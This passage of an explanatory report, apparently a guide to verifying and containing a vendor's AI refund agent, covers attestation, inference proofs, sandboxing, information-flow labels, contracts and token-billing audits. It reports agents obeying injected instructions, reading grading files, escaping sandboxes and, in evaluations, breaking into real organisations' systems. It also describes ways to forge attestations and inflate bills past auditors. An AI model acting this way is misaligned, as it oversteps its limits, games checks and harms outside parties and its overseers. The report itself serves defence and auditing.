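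The protocol depends on model companies keeping logs, processing requests honestly and not warning the operator. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines. For the refund contract, it would most likely be used in a dispute over subcontracting, where an authorised search could show that a code from a test claim had reached the account of a firm the vendor never mentioned.

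### Remote attestation, step by step

Even if the retailer knows the account, it doesn't know what software handled the claim. Remote attestation can provide evidence of this. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates running code from the machine's owner. If the vendor runs its refund agent in one, the environment can sign a report about the agent's code.

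The processor or its trusted firmware first measures the software as it loads. It computes a hash of each component and adds it to a running measurement M:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A different component, or the same components in a different order, gives a different final value.

The platform then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The processor uses a key protected by the hardware to sign a report containing the measurement and the challenge. Without the challenge, the vendor could save a report from a machine running the expected software and present it again months later.

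Next, a verifier checks the signature against certificates from the processor's maker. It confirms that the report contains the right challenge and that the processor has its security updates, and compares M with a list of approved values.

The last step ties the connection to the attested machine. Otherwise the vendor could run the approved software on one computer, forward every challenge to it, and process the refund claims on another. To prevent this, the attested software creates a pair of keys inside the protected environment and puts a hash of the public key in the signed report. The platform sends claims over a connection only after the other end proves it holds the matching private key.

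Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) name the parties to this process in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*.

| Role | What it does | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The vendor's machine |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The retailer or an attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The retailer's platform |
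| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | The processor's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The vendor or an independent auditor |

In this architecture, the owners of the verifier and the relying party also set the policies for each. For the retailer, the choice of reference value provider matters most. If the vendor alone supplies the approved value, a match shows only that the machine runs what the vendor says it should run. An auditor could instead read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, compile it and publish the resulting measurement. A match would then show that the auditor had examined the exact program the machine runs, and the retailer would not have to see the vendor's trade secrets.

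*Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes servers that handle AI requests. Apple publishes measurements of their software in a public log that it can add to but not change, and a customer's device sends requests only to servers that can attest to running software in the log. If a vendor did the same, it couldn't show the auditor one version and secretly run another for the retailer.

### What the measurement leaves out

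A measurement covers the components the system's designers chose to measure, usually those present at startup. An agent's decisions also depend on things that arrive later or run elsewhere.

| Outside the measurement | How it could change a refund | How to include it in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions loaded later | The harness starts, then fetches an order to refuse all doubtful claims | Add a hash of the instructions to the report, or let the measured code accept only approved versions |
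| Remote model calls | The harness sends the photograph to a model on another company's servers | Have the harness demand attestation from those servers |
| Tools | An outside service returns a false fraud score for the customer | Attest the service, or at least require signed results |
| Stored memory | A vendor employee edits notes on the customer's earlier claims | Sign the notes and use a counter to detect old copies |
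| Subcontractors | The measured code forwards the claim to another firm's agent | Block unapproved destinations in the measured code and attest the next machine |

The entry on remote models may matter most. If the vendor rents GPT-6 Astra, attestation of the vendor's machine covers only the harness. It can show that the approved harness sends claims to OpenAI's address and not to a relay, but not which model answers there. If the vendor runs a model with public weights on attested processors, it can include a hash of the weights in the evidence. The retailer can then compare it with the hash of the public files. A match is much stronger evidence of which model is running than any test of writing style.

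Even a complete measurement only identifies the program the retailer is dealing with, and the program may still work badly. The attested agent may misread the photograph every time. It may follow an instruction in the complaint to approve the claim, since the measured program is designed to read the complaint as input. An attacker may also exploit a programming error after startup to change the program's behavior in memory, which leaves the startup measurement unchanged.

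Attestation can still give the retailer some evidence that the vendor follows the rule on customer data. Watching the interface can't provide this, so without attestation the retailer has to take the vendor's word. An auditor can check that the program has no code for saving the photograph or sending it anywhere except to an approved model. If the whole path runs in attested environments, the retailer also has evidence that the vendor's staff can't simply copy the photographs from the machine's memory. However, an auditor can overlook a flaw, and some information may still leak through the timing of the program's work or the size of its messages.

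### Small overheads and cheap attacks

The slowdown from protected modes is small enough for ordinary use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in protected modes on Intel processors. Throughput fell by less than 10%, and responses took up to 20% longer. On Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and it fell less with larger batches and longer inputs. If the refund vendor spends $3,000 a month on computing for the model, making up an 8% loss would add about $260.

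The security is harder to assess, because the person with physical access to the machine may be the one whose honesty is in question. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) defeated protections from Intel and AMD by placing a device that cost about $50 between a processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) attacked machines with newer memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extracted the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, so an attacker could produce valid reports for software that wasn't running in a protected environment. It also showed that these forged reports could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on a protected main processor.

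Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable if the customer rents a machine in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other tenants or remote intruders, but less so if the refund vendor keeps the machine in its own office, where an employee could install such a device and sign whatever the retailer wants to see. The retailer can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to use a large cloud company's data centre and checking that the attested processor belongs there. The fraud would then succeed only if the cloud company took part or failed to notice someone opening its servers.

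### Proving a calculation

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on the hardware being honest. It shows that a particular model, applied to a particular input, produced a particular output. The vendor first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights W. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides its contents but prevents the vendor from changing them later. For an input x and an output y, the vendor then proves this statement:

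"I know weights W that match C, and running the model with W on x gives y."

It may be possible to check this without W, because checking a calculation can take much less information than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = D, where all three are n × n matrices. Ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Dr, which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 4,096, this is roughly 1,400 times fewer steps. If D is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, as long as the checker picks r from a large enough range after the other side has fixed D.

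A proof system runs these tests on hidden numbers. The checker can add some commitments without opening them. For example, combining the commitments to 3 and 5 gives a commitment to 8. This lets the checker test whether the hidden weights and intermediate results are consistent without learning their values. Steps other than simple sums and products need extra techniques, which is part of why proofs are slow.

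In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof took up to 15 minutes on a graphics processor and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the refund agent makes ten model calls per claim, the vendor needs 100,000 proofs a month. At 15 minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of computing, or about 35 processors running continuously. To reduce this, the vendor could commit to the inputs and outputs of all 100,000 calls, and the retailer could then pick 300 at random for proof. Those proofs would take about 75 hours. If all 300 were valid, the rule of three would put the share of false calls below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

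The vendor keeps its weights secret, but the checker still needs the commitment to them and the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. The checker also needs the input and output, or commitments to them, and a way to check the random choices that selected each word. The vendor can hide its instructions behind a separate commitment, as long as the proof shows that the agent used the same instructions each time.

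Someone also has to connect the commitment to a named model. The developer could publish the commitment, or an auditor with access to the weights could confirm which model it matches. Otherwise the proof shows only that the vendor used the same secret model throughout. That would still help the retailer, because its earlier tests of that model would remain valid.

The same technique can prove properties of a model. Suppose the vendor promises that its agent decides 95% of claims correctly. The vendor commits to the weights and instructions, the retailer reveals 1,000 test claims with known answers, and the vendor proves that at least 950 of the agent's answers were right. The vendor has to commit before it sees the claims, because otherwise it could train a model to pass. The vendor could also prove that decisions didn't change when the retailer changed only the customer's name. Each proof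 covers only the claims in the test, so the statistical limits on testing still apply.

### Cheaper checks for someone with the weights

If the checker is allowed to see the weights, it can recalculate a sample of answers. Different chips round differently, so even an honest vendor's results won't match exactly. Statistical checks therefore allow small differences and look for large ones.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact record of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer as the model generates an answer. The checker feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the words at once. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. In tests on models with up to about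 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) needs only the answer and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. The checker repeats those choices with its own copy of the model and measures how far the provider's tokens deviate. With 300 tokens, this method could distinguish a compressed 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. Tests that use only the text are much less reliable at detecting compressed models because the provider's random choices are unknown.

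| Method | What a pass shows | Cost | Largest model in the tests | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested processor (Chrapek and colleagues) | The measured software was loaded, if nobody has broken the hardware | 4% to 8% of throughput on an H100 | 70 billion parameters, on Intel processors | Approved measurements |
| Proof of inference (Sun and colleagues) | The committed model produced the output, except with a negligible chance of error | Up to 15 minutes per proof | 13 billion parameters | The commitment and the architecture |
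| Record of hidden values (Ong and colleagues) | The provider's calculation closely resembles the named model's | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a recalculation for each check | About 10 billion parameters | The weights and the full input |

The refund agent's full input includes the vendor's instructions. The vendor may refuse to show these to the retailer but agree to show them to an auditor, who could check a random sample of claims each month. If the model is closed, the auditor would also need the model company's cooperation, because neither the retailer nor the vendor has the weights.

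## What can a sandbox contain?

Even if a vendor proves who it is and which software it runs, that software may misuse whatever it can reach. A sandbox is a set of restrictions, enforced from outside a program, on the files, network addresses, tools and accounts that the program can use. The restrictions apply equally to a malicious agent, a mistaken one and one that follows an instruction hidden in a complaint, so the platform doesn't need to know which it is dealing with.

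A platform can restrict only what it controls. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of what they can do alone, and for the refund agent those limits depend on the access arrangement. With message-only access, the platform can limit only the data it puts in its messages. With action-visible access, it also chooses which of its tools the agent can call and which credentials (keys or tokens that give access to those tools) the agent receives. It can cut the agent off from the internet or wipe its memory only if it hosts the agent itself.

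### Layers around a hosted agent

Suppose the vendor delivers the refund agent as software that runs on the retailer's platform. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires.

The platform runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. It creates a new microVM for each claim and destroys it when the claim closes, so the agent can't carry the photograph of the torn coat into another customer's claim. Inside the microVM, the agent can read its own program and the current claim, and can write only to a temporary folder. Network rules let it contact only the retailer's tools and the model it uses. Its credentials let it look up one order and request one refund, and they expire when the claim closes, so anyone who stole them could do little with them.

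Network rules can still let a program leak data to a permitted address. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, studied third-party tools that do their advertised job but contain hidden code that leaks data. Among 91 such tools, a list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that tried to contact an unlisted address but none of the 20 that sent the data to a permitted one.

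Their remedy is to control what each copy of a program sees. Suppose the refund agent uses another company's tool to compare a complaint with the courier's delivery record. The courier is allowed to learn the tracking number but not the complaint.

1. The platform starts one copy of the tool with only the tracking number. This copy contacts the courier, and the platform saves the reply.
2. It then starts a second copy with the tracking number and the complaint. If this copy makes the same request, it gets the saved reply. The platform never forwards its requests to the courier.
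3. The second copy returns the comparison to the agent, and the platform discards both copies.

The copy of the tool that contacted the courier never had the complaint, so what the courier receives can't depend on it. Running the tool without the complaint enforces this independence, which a monitor watching a single execution can't do.

Aun and colleagues detected no leaks with this method in 153 runs of programs written to leak covertly. When they used address lists and labels on the tools' outputs instead, 33% of runs leaked, and 75% leaked with signature checks alone. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The researchers wrote the leaking programs themselves and searched for planted markers, so the result applies to those tests. Their proof covers any program, but it assumes the isolation works and leaves out leaks through timing.

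### What system-level recording adds

The platform should also record what happens inside the microVM, because an agent's own log leaves much out. If the agent starts a script, its log may show one command and none of the files that the script opened. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. In one test, an agent checked whether literature references were genuine. Its log showed a single step that looked up seven titles, but that step made 35 connections to a reference database.

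In the torn coat example, such a record would show whether any program had opened the photograph. The report "Photograph examined" would be false if none had, but the model might have ignored the picture even if a program had opened it.

Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant service or reading the files used for grading. A platform that checked only the results would not have detected this activity.

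They also gave agents add-ons containing malicious instructions. The agents carried out the instructions in 18 of 25 runs, and fixed rules about system calls detected 14 of the 18. In the four misses, the agent made a change inside its permitted folder that would do harm only later. The rules raised no false alarms in 32 runs without malicious behaviour, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, or 900 refund claims a month.

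### Permissions for the refund agent

The platform can build some of the most useful limits into its own tools, without hosting the agent. The refund agent needs only three tools: one to look up the order, one to ask the customer a question and one to request a refund. The refund tool takes a claim number and an amount. Its code, which the agent's output can't change, checks that the amount is within the $200 limit and that the order hasn't already had a refund, then finds the customer's card in the order record.

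The platform can also replace customer details with placeholders. The agent receives "Customer 58213" instead of a name, and the platform inserts the real name before it sends the answer. If every claim gets a new random number, the vendor can't use the numbers to link a customer's claims. The agent also can't see that someone claims a refund every week, but the platform can give it the number of earlier refunds. Placeholders work less well for free text and pictures. The customer may sign the complaint, or the photograph may show the address label on the parcel, and software that removes such details will miss some.

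A person decides on exceptions to the agent's limits. If a customer deserves a $260 refund, for example, an employee can approve it without raising the agent's limit. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of approval and includes a customer refund among its examples. The approval covers one exact call, here $260 for this order, and the agent can use it only once. The customer could still be paid twice if the bank pays but its confirmation never arrives and the agent tries again. To prevent this, the payment tool gives each refund a unique number, called an idempotency key, and never pays a refund with the same key twice.

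| Rule | What enforces it | What the retailer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No refund over $200 | The refund tool | Nothing on the vendor's side |
| One refund per order | The refund tool | Nothing on the vendor's side |
| Answer within 24 hours | A timer that passes late claims to an employee | Nothing on the vendor's side, if an employee's answer counts |
| Customer data only for the claim | Placeholders, plus network rules if the platform hosts the agent | Everyone who receives the complaint and the photograph |
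| No dependence on ethnicity | Removal of the name and address | That the remaining data don't reveal ethnicity |

The refund limits hold only if the agent has no other way to pay. A hand in the photograph or the wording of the complaint could reveal what the platform removed, so the retailer still needs its tests with matched claims to check the rule on ethnicity.

### Labels that travel with data

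Ordinary access control decides whether an agent may read a piece of data, such as a photograph. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent often has a legitimate reason to read sensitive data but should use it in only one way. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching a label to data and checking the label wherever the data might go next.

In APPA, a label has two parts: a set R of people or systems that may read the data, and a level of trust t. When an agent combines data with labels (R₁, t₁) and (R₂, t₂), the result gets the label

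(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Only readers cleared for both inputs may see the result, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trusted input.

Limiting an agent's output to people who may read everything it remembers is safe but soon becomes impractical. Suppose the retailer and customer A may read A's claim, and the retailer and customer B may read B's. An agent that remembers both claims has the reader set {retailer, A} ∩ {retailer, B} = {retailer}. It can no longer answer either customer, because its answer to one might contain something about the other. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this build-up of restrictions label creep.

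In an ordinary program, a tracker can often identify which inputs affected a particular output. A language model mixes everything in its context, so at present the only safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of all its inputs. Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks to test how much better system design could limit the spread of these labels' restrictions. Restrictions spread less when agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly, more agents shared the work, or only certain agents handled sensitive data. None of these measures stopped the spread completely, so someone still has to decide when to relax a label.

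An earlier system, CaMeL, avoids part of the problem by dividing the work between two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans the steps from the user's request, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. A separate program checks where data came from before each tool call. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, with policies enforced, a newer system that lets the second model use tools under label checks completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. But the models in that comparison resisted all 105 attacks even without enforcement, so the result shows a gain in usefulness but provides little evidence about security.

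APPA adds ways for an agent to continue after a check has blocked an action. For example, the agent can create a disposable branch that reads the untrusted complaint and returns only answers in a fixed form, such as "damage visible: yes". The main agent never reads the complaint, so it keeps its permissions. A manipulated branch could still return a false answer, so the retailer has to decide how far to trust the answer.

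Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 kinds of office task. With APPA, agents completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. Without enforcement, agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of runs. APPA therefore reduced usefulness only slightly, although the researchers designed these tasks alongside the system. On a benchmark from other developers, APPA again stopped every attack, but agents completed only 64% to 77% of the tasks.

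*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system for personal assistants, which checks every attempt to write or share data. At most 3.3% of protected items leaked. The system completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best defence that relied on the model's own judgment.

### Labels and opaque agents

Shim and colleagues assume that the agent and its tools are trustworthy and that only outsiders try to extract data. A retailer can't assume this about a vendor's agent, whose server can send the photograph elsewhere over a connection the retailer doesn't see.

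The platform also can't wipe the memory of an agent that runs on the vendor's machines. Strictly speaking, it would have to assume that any answer might contain data from any earlier claim, and by the calculation for customers A and B, it would have to block every answer. Aun and colleagues use such worst-case labels for remote tools that may remember earlier data. In their test, these labels prevented two leaks but also blocked three public posts by an honest tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

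APPA's checks on tool calls would work at the retailer's interface, but its disposable branches require control of the harness. One model completed 56.5% of tasks instead of 88% when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the branches. The retailer can recover some usefulness by accepting only answers in a fixed form, such as a decision, an amount and one of ten standard reasons. Such an answer has little room for another customer's data, but it gives the customer a less helpful explanation.

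### The confinement problem

Even a hosted agent with correct network rules has to produce some output, and any output can carry information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. He distinguished three kinds of channel for leaking data: storage that others can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

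The capacity of a legitimate channel is easy to calculate. Suppose the vendor receives a monthly usage report with the amount of every refund. There are 20,000 possible amounts from $0.01 to $200, so each reported amount can carry up to log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits. Over 10,000 claims, that is about 18 kilobytes, enough for some 350 postal addresses of 50 characters each. If the report shows only "granted" or "refused", the capacity falls to 10,000 bits, or about 25 addresses. If the vendor charges a fixed price per claim, the retailer can calculate the bill itself and needn't send a report. Lampson also recommended that the customer, not the program, determine what goes into such channels, and called this masking.

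Covert channels are harder to close. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little penalty, but covert ones only with an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much information covert channels can carry. Aun and colleagues reduced a timing channel between copies of a program from at least 37.9 bits per second to at most 0.61 by running the copies one after another instead of at the same time. That would still allow about 6.6 kilobytes a day.

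The refund agent's calls to its model are a much larger channel, since they contain the whole claim. Under Lampson's rule, if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too. The retailer could run a model with public weights inside its own environment. It could also open its own account with a model company and allow the agent to use only that account, but it would then have to trust the model company, rather than the vendor, with the photographs.

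Limiting what the agent reads gives a stronger guarantee than checking what it writes. *L3M* (2026) expresses this as

I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; state) ≤ amount of the secret that entered the agent,

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another and the state is everything the agent holds in memory. However much text the agent produces, it can't reveal more of a customer's address than it received. With a placeholder, it received none, although other details in the claim may still hint at where the customer lives.

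### Data already sent

A platform can revoke a credential to stop the vendor's agent from reading more orders, but this does nothing about the orders it has already read. The vendor may have copies of the torn coat photograph in its logs and backups, and its model supplier or a subcontractor may have others. If the retailer asks for deletion, the vendor can delete every copy it knows of and say so, but it can't prove no others exist. A hash of the photograph doesn't help, because it identifies the file but doesn't show where copies are.

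The retailer may not find out about a leak. Lampson noted that a program's poor work shows in its wrong outputs, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Neither attestation nor a contractual limit on data use can retrieve a leaked photograph.

The platform therefore has to decide what to share before it sends anything. It can first run the quick checks against its own records and send the photograph only if the claim passes. If 2,000 of the month's 10,000 claims fail, the vendor never receives those customers' photographs. For the rest, the platform can crop the photograph to the damaged area and remove the location data that phones often store in the file.

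### Isolation that nobody had checked

A sandbox also has to work as its designers intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environment had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The models broke into the systems of real organisations.

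Anthropic found the first three incidents in July 2026 after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. The review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. In a September assessment, it wrote that it believed none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, so their judgment was a poor substitute for isolation.

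A correctly configured sandbox can still fail. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, the models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Deliberately giving a model access can also lead to harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

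Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The retailer can do both for its refund agent. It can run a harmless test program in the agent's place before the first claim and after every change to the environment. The program tries to contact a blocked address, open another customer's claim and request a refund of $201. Each attempt should fail and appear in the system-level record. If the vendor or a cloud company manages part of the environment, the retailer should agree with them in writing on who runs these tests, since in Anthropic's case neither company had noticed the open connection.

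## What can contracts, audits and insurance secure?

A sandbox doesn't cover the vendor's servers, staff and suppliers, so for those the retailer depends on the vendor's promises and on what the vendor would lose by breaking them. Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim gets an answer within 24 hours | The platform | Its own timestamps |
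| No refund exceeds $200, and no order gets two | The platform | The payment ledger |
| The agent uses the named model and version | An auditor | Deployment records, the model company's invoices, recalculated samples |
| The vendor deletes photographs after 30 days | An auditor | The deletion program and a search of the systems the vendor lists |
| Only approved subcontractors receive claims | An auditor | Contracts, network settings, payment records |
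| No copy of a photograph survives anywhere | Nobody | A search can find copies but can't rule them out |
| No supplier has trained a model on the claims | Nobody, in practice | The supplier's own statement |

The retailer can sometimes replace a promise that nobody can check with a narrower one that an auditor can. For example, "The vendor uses customer data for nothing else" is nearly useless as a contract term, but the retailer could instead require the vendor to delete each photograph from four named systems within 30 days, and an auditor could inspect those systems.

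### Clauses for the refund contract

- **Changes.** The vendor gives 14 days' notice before it changes the model, the standing instructions or the harness. In an emergency it can give notice afterwards. The notice gives the retailer time to repeat its tests.
- **Logs.** The vendor keeps the text of model inputs, outputs and tool calls for a year, and sends the platform a hash of each day's log. If there is a dispute, the retailer can tell whether the vendor has rewritten the log since that day, though not whether it was accurate in the first place.
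- **Incidents.** The vendor reports a data leak or a run of wrong refunds within 24 hours and gives a fuller account within 72.
- **Subcontractors.** The vendor names every company that receives claims, asks before adding one, and binds each to the same duties.
- **Audits.** An independent auditor may inspect the systems that handle the retailer's claims once a year and after any serious incident. The clause specifies how soon the auditor gets access, and to which records.
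- **Liability.** The contract limits what the vendor can owe, and lists the breaches to which the limit doesn't apply.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act provides a precedent for the incident deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to give an early warning of exploited security flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The retailer still needs its own clause, because a series of wrong refunds is not a security flaw.

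If the customers are in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation already requires some of these terms. A company that processes personal data for another must have a written contract, get permission to use subcontractors, delete or return the data when the service ends and cooperate with audits. Two companies can settle these terms in a single contract, but agents from many companies need common rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance.

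### A penalty large enough to deter

If a breach is hard to detect, the penalty has to make up for the times when the vendor gets away with it. Let D be the probability of detection, P the penalty and G the gain from cheating. For a vendor that cares only about expected profit, cheating doesn't pay if

D × P > G.

Replacing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Luna would save the refund vendor up to $2,850 a month at ten model calls per claim, and about $20,000 a month at 70 calls. Suppose the retailer tests once a month with API-TAIL, which counts improbable answers. Its detection probability was 0.33 for one pair of models and 0.89 for another.

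- At 0.33, the penalty must exceed $20,000/0.33, or about $60,600.
- At 0.89, it must exceed $20,000/0.89, or about $22,500.

Both probabilities assume the vendor substitutes in a tenth of requests, and they would usually be higher for a vendor that always substitutes. If the test cannot detect substitution, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Infrequent testing also raises the penalty needed. With one test a year and a 0.33 probability of detection, the vendor could keep up to 12 months of savings before the test, so the penalty would have to exceed $727,000.

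False alarms make the penalty less effective because honest vendors sometimes pay it too. If the false-alarm rate is f, honesty reduces the expected penalty only from D × P to f × P, so the condition becomes (D − f) × P > G. In the weaker of the two tests, f was as high as 0.035, which raises the minimum penalty from $60,600 to about $67,800. An honest vendor would expect to lose about $2,400 a month to false alarms and have a 35% chance of paying at least once in a given year. It would probably raise its price or refuse the contract. The retailer can avoid this by auditing after an alarm and charging the penalty only if the audit confirms the substitution.

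A liability cap can make the penalty too small to deter substitution. Suppose the retailer pays $3 per claim, or $30,000 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fees. At a detection probability of 0.33, the expected penalty is at most $9,900. Substitution gains the vendor $20,000 a month before penalties, so it still earns about $10,100 after them. The test would deter substitution under this cap only if its detection probability were above 20,000/30,000, or about 0.67.

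The retailer could ask for a higher cap or exempt undisclosed model changes from it. It could also rely on its right to end the contract, since lost business doesn't count towards the cap. If honest service would earn the vendor $5,000 a month in profit over the remaining 12 months, termination would cost the vendor $60,000. With the capped penalty, the vendor would risk $90,000 in total. Its expected loss would be 0.33 × $90,000, or $29,700, which is more than the gain.

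Courts may also limit penalties. In the United States and other common-law countries, they can refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. The retailer's provable loss from a cheaper model might be a few wrong refunds, which would make a $60,600 penalty hard to defend. The retailer could more safely hold back part of the fee until the agent has passed its tests, but then the vendor can lose only that part.

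### Hidden tokens on the bill

Detection is especially difficult if the vendor charges by the token. Many models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI and Google charge for this reasoning as output, but customers see only a summary. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found that the hidden reasoning often contained more than ten times as many tokens as the answer.

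If each refund claim takes ten model calls and each call produces 1,000 output tokens, a month of claims uses 100 million output tokens, which cost $1,000 at Sol's price. A vendor that reported 2,000 tokens per call instead would add $1,000 to the bill, and the message "refund granted, lining torn" would be the same.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check such bills. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, managed to evade three of them.

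*CoIn* (2025) has the provider split the hidden reasoning into blocks and commit to them with hashes. An auditor samples some blocks and scores how well their meaning fits the answer. Hoque and colleagues attacked this scheme by repeating the genuine reasoning many times, which inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, enough to turn a $100 bill into one for $1,569. When they added a few tokens to each copy so that no two blocks had the same hash, the inflation was still 687%.

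The second method, PALACE, predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer. It learns this from data that the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues added the phrase "Think harder" and inflated token counts to about 5% of the training examples with short reasoning. Afterwards, the phrase raised PALACE's predictions by 247% on average, so the provider could report that many more tokens without raising suspicion.

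The third method is for customers who can read the reasoning. They still can't be certain of the token count, because a model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a running test that combines evidence from many requests, and the researchers proved that it detects any misreporting policy. But Hoque and colleagues inflated the total bill for 1,000 requests by 50.85% without reaching the test's alarm threshold. They added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and subtracted 41 from each of the others.

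In all three cases, the provider controlled some of the evidence. Hoque and colleagues suggest a meter in a trusted execution environment that counts tokens and signs the result. This would establish the count for visible text, but a provider could still feed the meter padded reasoning that the model never produced. Evidence for hidden reasoning has to come from the model's computation, through attestation or a cryptographic proof.

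A provider can also make its model long-winded even when the count is accurate. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways to do this and found that they lengthened the output substantially with little loss of usefulness. It also proposes that customers check for this by adding an instruction that normally makes answers longer. A much smaller effect than usual suggests that the provider has already lengthened them. The refund vendor could try this on its model supplier, but the retailer couldn't, because it doesn't write the prompts.

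Other pricing rules remove some of these incentives. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proved that charging in proportion to the number of characters is the only way to remove a provider's incentive to misreport how it splits text into tokens. This works for text the customer can see. For refunds, a fixed price per claim is simpler. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use was too variable and hard to predict for fixed prices to be practical, but refund claims are shorter and more alike, so average token use over 10,000 claims should be easier to estimate.

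### Paying for results

A fixed price gives the vendor a different reason to cheat, because the vendor earns more per claim by using a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) therefore favours paying for measurable results, and notes that several AI providers already promote such pricing. For refunds, the retailer could pay for each correct decision, but it would also have to pay to find out which decisions were correct.

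*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts with a cheap first check and an expensive second one. The retailer's code could check the order and the payment on every claim, and an employee could examine only the claims for which the first result justified the cost. Inspection can also cost as much as the customer would otherwise gain. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but inspecting it costs another 1, so no gain remains.

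If the retailer inspects claims at random and promises a large enough bonus for each inspected claim that proves correct, it can inspect almost none of them and still motivate the vendor. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it relies on unlimited payments. One of their remedies is to assume that the vendor never earns more after an inspection than without one.

In the $3-per-claim contract, substitution saves the vendor $2 per claim. If the retailer can withhold only the fee for an inspected claim, it has to inspect more than two-thirds of all claims to deter substitution, even if every inspection reveals it. At ten minutes each, that takes over 1,100 hours a month. A penalty that covers more than the inspected claim requires far fewer inspections, which is another reason to negotiate the liability cap carefully.

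Customers can also leave, and this can undermine payment by results. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, describe two ways:

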